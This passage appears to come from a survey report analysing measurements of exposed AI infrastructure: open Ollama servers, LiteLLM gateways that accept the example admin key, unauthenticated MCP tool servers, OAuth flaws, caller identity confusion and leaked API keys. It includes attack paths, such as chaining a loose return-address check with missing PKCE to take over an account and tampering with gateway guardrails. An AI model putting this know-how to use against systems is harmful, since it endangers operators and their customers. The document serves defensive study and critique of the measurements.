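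SentinelLABS does not report testing whether each host requires a login, so its total is a count of reachable servers. Many of them probably accept requests from anyone, because Ollama ships without authentication, according to RedHunt Labs' *AI Exposure and CTEM*. Anyone who can reach such a server can list its models through one address and run them through another. The two sources disagree about Ollama's default network setting. RedHunt Labs says Ollama is open to every network from the start, while SentinelLABS says it accepts connections only from its own machine until the operator changes a setting, which would mean that someone opened each of these servers, knowingly or not.

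Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, and SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that they are connected to outside software. Tool calling does not establish this, because a model may be able to propose tool calls with no agent attached to carry them out. A stranger who reached the refund agent's model directly could get it to propose a £240 refund, but the refund would not be paid without the agent to carry it out.

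In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr, an engineer at the security company Intruder, tested directly whether servers required a login. Marr searched public records of website certificates for hostnames that suggested AI services, such as those beginning with `ai.` or `llm.`, and found about a million exposed services. More than 5,000 were Ollama servers that listed a model. Marr sent each of these the word "Hello", and 1,652 (31%) answered without asking for a credential.

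Some of the other 69% may also have lacked a login. A server can fail to answer because the model doesn't fit in its memory or the request times out, and a server that lists its models to a scanner has apparently already answered one request from a stranger. The 31% is therefore a minimum for the share of this sample without a login. Marr also counted 518 models that passed prompts on to well-known commercial models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A stranger who used one of these could be spending the operator's money.

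Cisco reported in September 2025 that 18% of exposed servers were open in the same way. Its sample differs too much from Marr's to establish the upward trend that Marr sees. According to RedHunt Labs, Cisco found just over 1,100 Ollama servers through Shodan, and nearly 20% of them were running models that anyone could use. Servers with no model installed would lower that percentage but not Marr's, because Marr queried only servers that listed a model. RedHunt Labs also cites a later Shodan figure of close to 90,000 reachable servers. That figure is a snapshot, so it does not conflict with a total of 175,108 built up over most of a year.

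Marr's sample also allows a comparison between programs:

| Program | Purpose | Exposed | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | Builds agents | Over 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | Builds agents | Over 2,650 | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

All four programs come from the same collection of hostnames, so the differences probably come more from the software than from the search. Open WebUI has user accounts built in, while an Ollama operator who wants a login has to put another program in front of it. Even a small number of open servers can matter. One open Flowise server displayed a list of stored credentials but hid their values. Marr points out that an attacker could have used the bot's tools, which work with those credentials, without seeing a key.

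### Gateways

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that can hold keys for several model providers. Its master key serves as the administrator's password, and its setup guide uses `sk-1234` as the example. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Wiz, found that 9.6% of 3,074 public gateways accepted this key.

Wiz found exposed LiteLLM gateways through Shodan in February 2026, and 294 of them accepted the example admin key "sk-1234" (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin*, 2026). Of these, 191 had no key set and would have accepted any string. The other 103 still had the example key from the guide.

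The larger group was exposed because of a design choice in LiteLLM. Setting the master key also turns on authentication, and before version 1.82.0 a gateway started without a key treated every caller as an administrator. An operator who forgot to set the key therefore got a gateway that worked normally but was open to everyone. If LiteLLM had required a key to start, the operator would have noticed the mistake within seconds.

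If the shop's gateway had been one of the 294, a stranger could have copied the model provider's key, read customers' conversations with the refund agent, and used any tool servers connected to the gateway.

The other 90% of gateways refused one particular key, but their own keys may still have been weak. Shriki also found a flaw in LiteLLM's login code that let callers bypass the key on hundreds of public gateways. On the other hand, some of the 294 may have been honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and record attackers. Researchers would have good reason to make these accept the best-known key.

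When Wiz scanned again in August, it found more than 85,000 instances, but most appeared to be honeypots or test systems, so Wiz does not compare this count with its earlier one. There is no reliable figure for any date after February. On 9 September, the setup guide still used `sk-1234`, with a comment that operators should replace it.

### Tool servers

Under the MCP revisions in use when these scans took place, every connection opened with an `initialize` message. Servers answered it in a standard format, which made them easy to recognise. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Shodan and FOFA, a similar search engine, for traces of the protocol and collected 28,715 candidate addresses. Their script sent `initialize` to each address and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid reply.

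| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Two of the researchers then checked a random sample of 100 servers by hand and found one that was not an MCP server. One error in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, or some 430 of the 7,973, which would not change the overall results much. But they did not check whether the script had put the servers in the right row of the table.

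A later step in the study gives some idea of those errors. Zhou and colleagues found that 32 of the 1,118 servers that advertised OAuth registration required no authentication, so the reported share of open servers may be slightly too low. They also discarded 387 as redundant, for example because several addresses led to the same deployment. If duplicates are as common in the rest of the data, the 7,973 entries represent far fewer separate deployments.

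The method could also have overstated the share of open servers. The script counted only servers that returned a valid protocol message, so it may have excluded servers that rejected the first request with a bare 401 status.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's customer-management system intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The researchers reported the exposure, and it received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They do not give the sample size, so readers cannot use this case to estimate how many of the 3,233 servers hold real data.

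Censys used a different search method and found more servers. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 on 28 April 2026, four days after the company began collecting this data. By 6 May the dataset had passed 21,000, probably mostly because the scanner was still finding servers that already existed. The total includes only servers whose offerings Censys could list without logging in.

Censys's count of 12,520 is higher than the 3,233 open servers found by Zhou and colleagues partly because the two teams counted servers differently. Zhou and colleagues merged entries that shared an address and port. Censys counted each service separately, even when several shared an address, and found 177 services at one address. It also found 4,823 services that respond only to callers that know their hostname.

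Censys sorted the servers by the names of their tools. It found 1,056 that offered database queries and 687 that offered control of the underlying system, including about 90 with tools called `run_command` or something similar. Nine appeared to process payments, so they are the closest match to the shop's refunds server. One of these advertised `CreatePayment` and `ListPayments`.

Censys did not run any of these tools, so a tool called `CreatePayment` may do nothing, or may require a credential when called. A server named `prod-corp-mcp-server` offered what looked like production database settings and API keys, but Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot or a deliberate fabrication.

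Censys found that about 89% of the servers reported the March 2025 version of MCP, and fewer than 2% reported the June or November 2025 versions. These figures may understate how many operators had adopted the later versions and their security improvements. In the MCP handshake, the client proposes a version, and a server that supports it replies with the same one. If the Censys scanner proposed the March version, many up-to-date servers would have reported it too.

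### Why the tool-server totals differ

The security company Knostic identified 1,862 MCP servers in a scan and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools without a login (Goldberg, *Exposing the Unseen*). *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposal for an Agent Identity Protocol, reports that the scan found no authentication on any of approximately 2,000 servers, which is a much stronger claim than the results support.

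Knostic found its servers by looking for ones that answered an unauthenticated handshake. Servers that demanded a credential at that point would almost certainly have been left out of the sample, so a result of 100% was nearly guaranteed. Zhou and colleagues included protected servers in their total and found that about 59% required some kind of credential.

TrendAI's *MCP Security* counted only servers with neither client authentication nor encryption. It found 492, which together offered 1,402 tools, and about 74% of the servers ran on the large cloud platforms. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, published on 28 April 2026, reports that the number had almost tripled. Saleme (2026), in *May 2026*, gives the figures as 492 in July 2025 and 1,467 in the update. Censys counted more than eight times as many servers for 28 April as TrendAI reported in the update, but its total includes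 servers that encrypt their traffic and have no login, which TrendAI excludes.

GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* describes a preliminary search in June 2026 for MCP servers that run on uvicorn, a common Python web server. The team probed nearly 62,000 combinations of host, port and path and found 2,305 open servers. These included 260 entries for a server called `news-extractor`, all but two of them on one company's network. GuidePoint removed the repeated entries, leaving 2,045. Censys had found 262 servers with the same name in April, so a single operator may also account for about 2% of Censys's total.

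| Scan | Date | Servers included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | Answered a handshake without a login | 1,862 |
| TrendAI | July 2025 | No login and no encryption | 492 |
| TrendAI | April 2026 | Exposed servers in TrendAI's follow-up | 1,467 |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Completed a handshake without a login | 12,520 |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | Returned a valid reply, with or without a login | 7,973, of which 3,233 open |
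| GuidePoint Security | June 2026 | Listed what they offered without a login, on uvicorn only | 2,045 |

These totals cannot be treated as a time series because most of the variation comes from the search method. TrendAI's two figures are the best evidence of growth because the same team produced both, although a better search could also have raised the second. Only Zhou and colleagues provide a usable denominator for the share of servers without authentication.

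GuidePoint's team completed the exercise in under a day, using an AI system to write the scanning code. An attacker could compile the same list just as quickly, so an operator who exposes a tool server by mistake should not assume it will go unnoticed.

### Private networks, public data and classifiers

Most companies' AI services probably run on private networks, which internet scanners can't reach. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software. Shriki reports that LiteLLM is in about a third of cloud environments, based on Wiz's data. But Wiz found only 3,074 gateways on the public internet in February.

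The 40.55% figure is therefore weak evidence about private tool servers. Operators may leave out authentication more often on a private network because they expect the network to keep outsiders out. The shop's refunds server would probably be on such a network. If it did not require authentication, an intruder who had taken over any other machine there could call it, and no internet scan would have recorded the weakness.

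The scans also do not distinguish servers left open by mistake from those left open deliberately. The 69 servers named `weather` that Censys found may be open on purpose, but each counts the same in the total as an open customer database.

None of these scans covered classifiers or approval services. Such services would be hard to find because they share no standard protocol, and so give no common reply that a search engine could index. The closest evidence comes from LiteLLM, which lets administrators set up classifiers, called guardrails, to check prompts and responses. On the 294 gateways that accepted the example key, a stranger could have tampered with any guardrails the operator had configured.

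The 2,428 servers with OAuth may also include some that never check a token's audience.

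## Code analysis and live tests of tool-server authorisation

A scan can show that a tool server asks for an OAuth token, but not whether its sign-in process keeps out unauthorised users. To test that, researchers have to go through the process and send requests that a secure server would refuse. Zhou and colleagues did this with 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers they had found, and all 119 had at least one flaw. Other teams have analysed source code, which covers thousands of servers but does not show how operators run them.

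### How 2,428 servers became 119

Zhou and colleagues wanted to register a test client with each server automatically, because manual registration would have meant separate work for every server. They therefore started with the 1,118 servers whose metadata advertised dynamic registration, which gives a client ID to any program that submits its details. About nine in ten of these then dropped out:

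| Reason for removal | Servers removed | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of another entry | 387 | 731 |
| No authentication required | 32 | 699 |
| Company access controls kept the testers out | 316 | 383 |
| Connection or sign-in failed | 207 | 176 |
| The advertised registration address did not work | 50 | 126 |
| The server returned a response without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

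The testers connected to the remaining servers with an ordinary client, the Copilot assistant in VS Code, and recorded the traffic. Their software reconstructed each sign-in from the recording. It found some flaws in the recordings alone, such as a request without PKCE, the one-time secret that protects an authorisation code. To find others, it changed a request, for example by substituting a different return address, and checked whether the server accepted it. The testers inspected the consent pages by hand.

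The software raised 379 alerts, and manual review confirmed 325 of them. The researchers used their own accounts and did not complete any attack that would have involved another user's data.

### Nine missing checks

Zhou and colleagues sort the flaws into four groups. A server can appear in several rows:

| Group | Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 (96%) |
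| Client registration | The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 (10%) |
| Delegated sign-in | The server requires PKCE from the agent but does not use it with the outside service | 12 (10%) |
| Delegated sign-in | Someone can alter the return address while it passes through the outside sign-in | 7 (6%) |
| Clients on users' machines | The server lets a client omit PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 (68%) |
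| Clients on users' machines | The consent page does not show where the code will go | 72 (61%) |
| General OAuth errors | The server does not compare the return address strictly with the registered one | 28 (24%) |
| General OAuth errors | An authorisation code works more than once | 6 (5%) |
| General OAuth errors | The value that ties a response to its request is missing or predictable | 3 (3%) |

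These counts add up to 335, ten more than the stated total of 325. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is too small to change the overall findings.

Of the 28 servers with loose address checks, 15 sent codes to a completely different domain. The other 13 accepted only smaller changes, such as a nonexistent path, which are harder to exploit.

Delegated sign-in means that the tool server also signs the user in to an outside service, as the shop's accounting tool server did in an earlier example. Of the 119 servers, 81 work this way. The tool server has to keep track of where to send the user after she signs in there. Forty of the 81 put this information in a field that passes through her browser, and seven of those did not check whether anyone had changed it.

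### How two flaws lead to account takeover

One server in the study let AI tools create, read, change and delete documents in a user's workspace. It did not check that the return address in a sign-in request belonged to the client, so an attacker could receive the authorisation code after the user approved the request. It also did not require PKCE, so the attacker could exchange the code for a token without knowing any secret. A user who followed a malicious link and clicked "approve" on the genuine site could therefore lose control of the account. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-69898.

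The address check matters more here. PKCE does not help if the attacker started the sign-in, because the attacker then chose the secret.

When an attacker registers a new client, PKCE fails for the same reason, and the address check fails because the attacker registered the address. The user's last protection is a consent page that shows an unfamiliar program or destination, but 72 of the servers hid the destination. Seven of the nine catalogue entries resulting from the study concern open registration.

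The shop can avoid this attack on its refunds server by registering the agent in advance and turning dynamic registration off.

### Why all 119 servers failed

The result of 119 out of 119 is largely due to how Zhou and colleagues chose the servers. They selected servers that offered dynamic registration, which MCP recommended until November 2025, and counted accepting any return address as a flaw. A server that accepts any return address is using the feature without optional restrictions, so a rate near 100% was likely from the start. The 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise dynamic registration may rarely have this flaw.

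A better measure is the 102 servers (86%) that failed on PKCE, the consent page or both, because the selection did not depend on either. Fifty-one of them failed on both. But the 86% may not apply to OAuth servers in general, because the 316 servers behind company access controls may be better protected than the 119 that the researchers could test. If none of the 316 had any flaw, 27% of the two groups together would have one. The study does not rule out this extreme case.

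The tests also stop once the server has issued a token. The nine flaws don't include a tool server accepting a token meant for another service or failing to check that order 8812 belongs to the customer, so the shop's refunds server could pass every test and still refund the wrong person.

A newer live test, *Exposed by Design* (2026), reports a similarly high rate, with at least one authentication weakness in 380 of 414 audited MCP servers (91.8%). Exactly the same share reportedly lacked OAuth, so "authentication weakness" may mean little more than lacking OAuth, in which case a server with a strong API key would also be counted as weak. The 68 vulnerabilities reported to developers are more specific evidence, but only 19 of them were public at the time.

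### Caller identity confusion

A server that issues tokens correctly can still use one caller's authority to serve another. Suppose the refunds server stores the token from customer 5531's first request in a variable that all requests share. A second agent then calls the refund tool without a token, and the server uses the stored one. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. It is a form of the confused deputy problem, but the second caller does not have to trick the server or steal anything.

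Huang and colleagues looked for this flaw in the code of 6,137 open-source MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software finds the functions that a server offers as tools. It then follows the code from each tool to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, writing a file or calling an outside service, and looks for an authorisation check along the way. If there is a check but the code does not show whether it applies to every call, the software runs the server and tests whether a call to the tool succeeds.

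The researchers judged 2,846 servers insecure and describe three types of failure. The totals below come from adding up the categories in their results:

| Type of failure | Effect in the refunds server | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| No authorisation check | Anyone who can reach the server can request a refund | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | The server signs in once at startup and uses that authority for every caller | 242 |
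| Checks during operation that rely on shared memory or cover only some calls | One customer's sign-in opens the tool to the next caller | 1,639 |

The three rows add up to 3,160, so some servers have more than one type of failure.

Huang and colleagues report that 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) were insecure. However, they classify only 2,554 as secure and do not say what happened to the other 737. If the software could not analyse those servers, the correct rate is 52.7% (2,846 of 5,400), because dividing by 6,137 treats all 737 as secure. Their separate figure for developer tools, 52% insecure, already excludes unclassified servers.

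On a sample of 100 projects, the software's authorisation detection missed 7.7% of cases in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false-positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8% respectively. These errors could move the result by several percentage points, but not enough to make the problem rare.

### Local servers with one user

It is less clear how many of the 2,846 servers ever have a second caller. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send requests over a network to a server that a legitimate user has already authorised. But many MCP servers run locally over stdio, where a second caller is unlikely. A personal calendar server might load one token from its environment at startup and use it for every call. This follows the standard, but the study could still count the server as insecure.

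The results do not separate local servers from remote ones. In the live tests, the researchers called both kinds in the same way, through a proxy. A successful call therefore showed that the code did not distinguish between callers, but it did not show that a stranger could have reached the server.

The researchers also examined 87 popular MCP-related projects, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. Eight of them (9%) had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server, and other people had already reported two of those. In the larger study, 43 of the 66 classified servers with that many stars (65%) counted as insecure. The samples differ and the smaller study counted only severe problems, but the gap suggests that many of the flagged servers would be hard to exploit in normal use.

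Oliveira and Fiser faced the same difficulty in *Hunt Them All*, when they used language models to search some 19,000 MCP server repositories for vulnerabilities. They manually reviewed 438 findings that remained after three rounds of automated analysis, and confirmed only 93. They dismissed 56% as irrelevant in context, including some on stdio servers, where an attacker who could reach the server would already be a more serious problem.

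Seven of the 93 confirmed vulnerabilities allowed an attacker to bypass an existing authentication check. Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing authentication as a vulnerability, because they regarded it as normal for MCP servers. Among the published vulnerabilities in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), inadequate access control also contributed to only a minority, 4 of 24, while unsafe handling of input contributed to 18.

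A local server becomes dangerous when someone makes it available to other people. Suppose an employee runs a tool server for Slack on a laptop and later moves it, unchanged, to a shared machine so that colleagues can use it. Every colleague's agent can now read and post messages with the first employee's access. Huang and colleagues found a Slack server and an Amazon cloud-cost server that sign in once with a powerful credential and use it for every call. The shop's refunds server has many customers from the start, so the flaw would be serious there immediately.

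*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes a related fault from developers' bug reports, in which a server authenticates the client but then runs tools without checking the client's permissions. The refunds server would have this fault if it accepted a token with the scope `refunds:read` for a call to `create_refund`.

### What the official libraries leave out

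Many developers build on a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the messages between agent and server, instead of writing the protocol code themselves. A check missing from the SDK can therefore be missing from every program built with it. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) identified 275 clauses in the June 2025 MCP specification and compared the ten official SDKs with them.

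Only 59 of those clauses are unconditional requirements. The others are recommendations, options or conditional requirements. Yang and colleagues argue that developers treat such clauses as features they can skip, although some protect users. Their software searched each SDK for code that might implement a clause, then used a language model to judge whether it did. It found 1,270 omissions, ranging from 80 in the Go SDK to 211 in the PHP SDK. About a fifth of the omissions concerned unconditional requirements.

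Manual checks of 20 reported omissions per SDK found that 14% were false alarms. The rate was 35% for Python, the SDK about which the researchers sent maintainers the most reports. The researchers classed 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable, but they counted any omission that gives an attacker some control over the content or timing of a message. This test is very broad and includes even a missing setting for how often programs check that a connection is alive. The maintainers' response is more informative. They acknowledged 20 of the 26 problems reported to them and gave five high priority.

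One of the high-priority problems was that the Python client attached tokens to requests without checking that the right authorization server had issued them. It did check that each token existed and had not expired, but an agent could still send a token meant for one server to another.

In the shop, the courier's tool server might receive the token for the refunds server. The audience check would not stop the courier from using it there, because the token was meant for the refunds server. A key-bound token would prevent that misuse.

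Most of the 275 clauses do not concern authorisation, and an application can add a check that its SDK lacks. The 1,270 omissions are therefore places to look for problems, and do not measure the share of deployed servers that are unsafe.

### Ordinary OAuth services in 2022

OAuth errors were common long before AI agents. *OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022) tested 100 identity providers, the services that sign people in and issue tokens. Most were run by popular websites. On average, providers failed 20% of the tests for mandatory security requirements, and 97 had no protection against at least one threat in the OAuth threat model.

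Some of these results can be set beside those of Zhou and colleagues:

| Finding | Identity providers, 2022 | MCP servers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unmitigated threat or confirmed flaw | 97% | 100% |
| Clients can omit PKCE (or weaken it, in the MCP study) | 100% | 68% |
| Return address not matched exactly or strictly | 47% | 24% |
| Authorisation code works more than once | 14% | 5% |
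| Anyone can register a client with any return address | None supported dynamic registration | 96% |

The first row is the least useful because Philippaerts and colleagues ran up to 113 tests on each provider and assumed a very powerful attacker. The more tests a study runs, the more likely it is that every service fails at least one. Philippaerts and colleagues also point out that an attacker may not be able to exploit an unmitigated threat.

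The next three rows suggest that the MCP servers were no worse than ordinary providers at familiar OAuth checks, and perhaps better. The two studies define the failures differently, so the size of the gaps means little. The MCP servers are also newer. In 2022 the security guidance that calls for PKCE was still a draft, and some operators gave that as their reason for not following it. The final version, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, came out in January 2025.

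The clearest difference is open registration, as the providers in the 2022 study knew their clients in advance. Only one of those providers used clients without a credential, so a thief who stole an authorisation code from one of the other 99 would usually also have needed the client's secret. All 119 MCP servers had clients that run on users' machines or in other places where they cannot reliably keep a secret. A missing PKCE check is therefore more dangerous on an MCP server, although it was more common among the older providers.

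### What the proposed remedies would fix

Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers with open registration keep a list of permitted return addresses. A strict list would stop the attack on the 114 affected servers, but each new web-based agent would have to apply for a place on it. They also suggest limiting how many clients one internet address can register, which would do little against an attacker who needs only one client.

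As a longer-term fix, the paper recommends replacing dynamic registration with client metadata documents. An attacker could still publish a document on another domain under the name "Shop Support Agent", so the authorization server would also have to reject untrusted domains or show the domain clearly to the user.

The PKCE problem on 81 servers is easier to fix. The authorization server can refuse any request that lacks PKCE or uses the weak form, in which the challenge is the secret itself. MCP already requires agents to use PKCE, so the change should not affect agents that follow the standard.

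On 72 servers, the consent page omits the return address. Showing it would help least with `localhost` addresses, which look the same for a genuine program and a malicious one.

For delegated sign-in, the tool server can keep the return address in its own records and send only a random reference through the browser. This would fix the flaw on seven servers, because an attacker who changes the reference gains nothing. Comparing return addresses strictly would fix another 28.

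Fixing caller identity confusion requires a change inside the tool server. Huang and colleagues propose that the server create a session when a client first connects and tie it to that client's identity, token and connection. Their sample code compares a name supplied by the client with a stored one, which is not enough because any caller can supply the same name. The July 2026 revision of MCP has no sessions, so a server that follows it has to verify the token on every request and use only credentials stored for that token's subject.

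Huang and colleagues also suggest running tool servers in a sandbox. This could stop a stranger from reading files on the machine, but not from issuing refunds through a server that is supposed to issue them.

Yang and colleagues want SDK maintainers to test every release against the specification, and the MCP maintainers have invited the researchers to contribute to such tests. Checking all ten SDKs cost about $542 in model fees, or 20 cents per clause, so money is not much of an obstacle. The tests would catch an SDK that lacks an issuer check, but not an operator who turns the check off. The researchers also recommend making the most important optional clauses mandatory.

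A hosting platform can require authentication for every server it runs. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that 53 of 56 reachable servers on the platform Smithery required authentication and the other three failed to connect. Of 20 reachable servers hosted elsewhere, ten required authentication and seven were open.

The sample is small, and careful developers may prefer Smithery. Sohail recorded only whether a server refused an anonymous request, so Smithery's sign-in might still have some of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found. A mistake in a shared sign-in system would affect every server behind it. Requiring sign-in would also make it harder for outside researchers to inspect those servers' tools for malicious instructions.

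Defaults in SDKs and platforms still have the large advantage of protecting operators who do not know that anything is missing. Philippaerts and colleagues found that most operators were unaware of the gaps in their services, and that some programmers had assumed their OAuth library handled security.

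## Counts and surveys of how credentials are stored and shared

A tool server that checks its callers correctly can still handle its own credentials insecurely. The refunds server needs a credential for the payment provider, and in the simplest setup this is a static key that can refund any of the shop's payments. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study from Astrix, which sells security products for machine identities, estimates that 53% of open-source MCP servers relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are typically long-lived tokens tied to a user's own account. Only 8.5% used OAuth.

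### What the README files show

GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so Astrix ran many narrow queries, such as one for the name of a common configuration file, and sorted the results by the number of stars users gave each project. This produced 5,205 repositories, with popular projects overrepresented. Astrix had a language model read each project's README, but not its code, and record which credentials the server needed and how it received them.

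The survey's percentages are probably based on about 3,600 servers, because about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper on credentials for agents, however, describes the survey as an analysis of 5,205 servers. The model could not identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. If all of those used OAuth, OAuth's share would be 35% instead of 8.5%. If they all used static keys, the static share would be almost 80%.

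Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on 30% of live remote servers, but they looked at the credential that an agent presents to a tool server. Astrix looked mainly at the credential that the tool server presents to the service behind it. If the refunds server required an OAuth token from the agent and held an API key for the payment provider, Zhou and colleagues would count it under OAuth, and Astrix would count it under static keys.

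Many open-source servers also run locally over stdio, where they should take credentials from their environment under the MCP specification. This probably explains much of Astrix's finding that 79% of servers with API keys read them from environment variables.

### Keys in public code and web pages

The largest count of leaked keys comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells software that finds exposed credentials, scanned public code on GitHub and found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, of which 1,275,105 belonged to AI services. The AI total was 81% higher than in 2024, while the number of public commits (saved changes to code) grew by 43%.

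GitGuardian reports 34% growth in secrets of all kinds, based on a revised figure for 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites GitGuardian's earlier 2024 total of 23.77 million, which would make the increase about 21%. GitGuardian has since reprocessed its old data with a better filter for false alarms. The paper also warns that such a count is not a census, because it depends on what the vendor's detectors recognise.

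MCP configuration files contained 24,008 different secrets, and 2,117 of them worked when GitGuardian tested them. More may have worked, because GitGuardian has no test for many kinds of credential. Some setup guides encourage these leaks by telling users to type a key directly into the configuration file.

Scans of source code miss keys that appear only when a developer builds and publishes a website. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the landing pages of about ten million websites as a browser would load them. They found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, and the keys had been public for 12 months on average.

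| Search | Possible keys found | Working when tested |
|---|---|---|
| MCP configuration files on GitHub (GitGuardian) | 24,008 | 2,117 (9%) |
| OpenAI keys on websites (Demir and colleagues) | 1,037 | 181 (17%) |
| Stripe payment keys on websites (Demir and colleagues) | 654 | 277 (42%) |

The OpenAI and Stripe strings that failed the test were mostly real keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced. Other owners left their keys active. GitGuardian retested keys that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. This share is much higher than those in the table because it excludes keys that had already stopped working when GitGuardian first tested them.

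Even after a warning, owners often delete an exposed key without revoking it. Within two weeks of notices from Demir and colleagues, the number of keys visible on the affected websites fell by 50%, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Anyone who had copied a deleted key, or found it in an archived page, could still use it until it was revoked.

In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) scanned 972,546 AI applications on Hugging Face and two other hosting platforms and found 3,418 different tokens written into 4,846 of them. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found credentials written into 107 of 17,022 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. Both rates are below 1%, but copying spreads the leaked credentials further. One token from the hosting company Replicate's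 own team also appeared in 76 other applications. Credentials that developers had removed from their skills remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code.

Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI-assisted programming in 72% of the cases with hardcoded credentials. They do not give the share for skills without leaks, so this does not show that AI tools caused the leaks. GitGuardian reported that in 2025, 3.2% of commits co-written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. By December, the rate for Claude Code commits had fallen to about the human level.

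### What a stolen key allows

A key for a model can expose data as well as run up a bill. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon found 2,863 working Google keys on public web pages that also gave access to Google's Gemini models. Many of the developers had followed Google's advice that keys for services such as Maps were safe to publish, but when someone enabled Gemini in the same project, the old key could start to give access to Gemini too.

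A thief with such a key could read files that the owner had uploaded to Gemini, generate charges of thousands of dollars a day, or use up the owner's quota. If the refund agent depended on that quota, it would stop answering customers. Google has said that new keys created in its AI Studio will work only with Gemini by default, and that it will block keys it knows have leaked.

The damage a tool's leaked key can do depends on the service behind the tool. The 119 working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found gave write access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. A single token accounted for 3,496. If the shop's payment key leaked, a thief could request refunds directly from the payment provider and bypass every check in the refunds server.

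A gateway key can give access to models from several companies. According to GitGuardian, leaks of keys for OpenRouter, a hosted gateway, grew faster in 2025 than leaks of any other type of key it tracks. A spending limit on an OpenRouter key would cap the financial loss from a leak. With a self-hosted gateway, a leaked master key can also expose the model providers' keys.

### Whether agents have their own identities

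Leaked keys do not show how many agents share one, so the evidence on sharing comes mainly from surveys. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body. Aembit, which sells identity products for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In January 2026, 228 IT and security professionals answered online. One question asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action, and respondents could choose more than one answer:

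| Answer | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

Baron concludes that most agents borrow an identity, but the survey counted organisations, not agents. A company with one agent on its own identity and 40 on a shared account would appear in both rows. The first row is also ambiguous, since several agents in one application may share the application's identity. According to the summary, 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, but in the full results these are organisations that cannot do so "very clearly".

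The Cloud Security Alliance ran an earlier survey for Strata, another seller of identity software, which helped write the questions. It drew 285 responses in September and October 2025. The alliance reports that 44% of respondents "use or plan to use" static API keys for agents, 43% usernames and passwords, and 35% shared service accounts. Strata's own summary gives 44% as the share that use static keys, without mentioning plans. But only 40% of organisations had agents in production, according to the alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), so many of the others were presumably describing pilots or plans.

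Organisations cannot give an identity to an agent they don't know about. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access. Okta sells identity products too, and all three sponsors benefit if customers believe their current controls are inadequate.

Strata's 44% and Astrix's 53% are not directly comparable, because Strata's survey counts organisations, including their plans, while Astrix counts software projects. Only 9% of Baron's respondents said that their agents' credentials are rarely or never replaced, yet most of the leaked keys that GitGuardian retested had gone at least three years without replacement. Leaked keys probably belong to less careful owners than average, but a third of Baron's respondents did not know how often credentials are replaced,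 so the true share that are rarely or never replaced could be well above 9%.

Counts based on public code understate how often companies hardcode secrets in their internal repositories. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The company suggests that developers take less care when they expect only colleagues to read the code.

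### Why shared and long-lived keys persist

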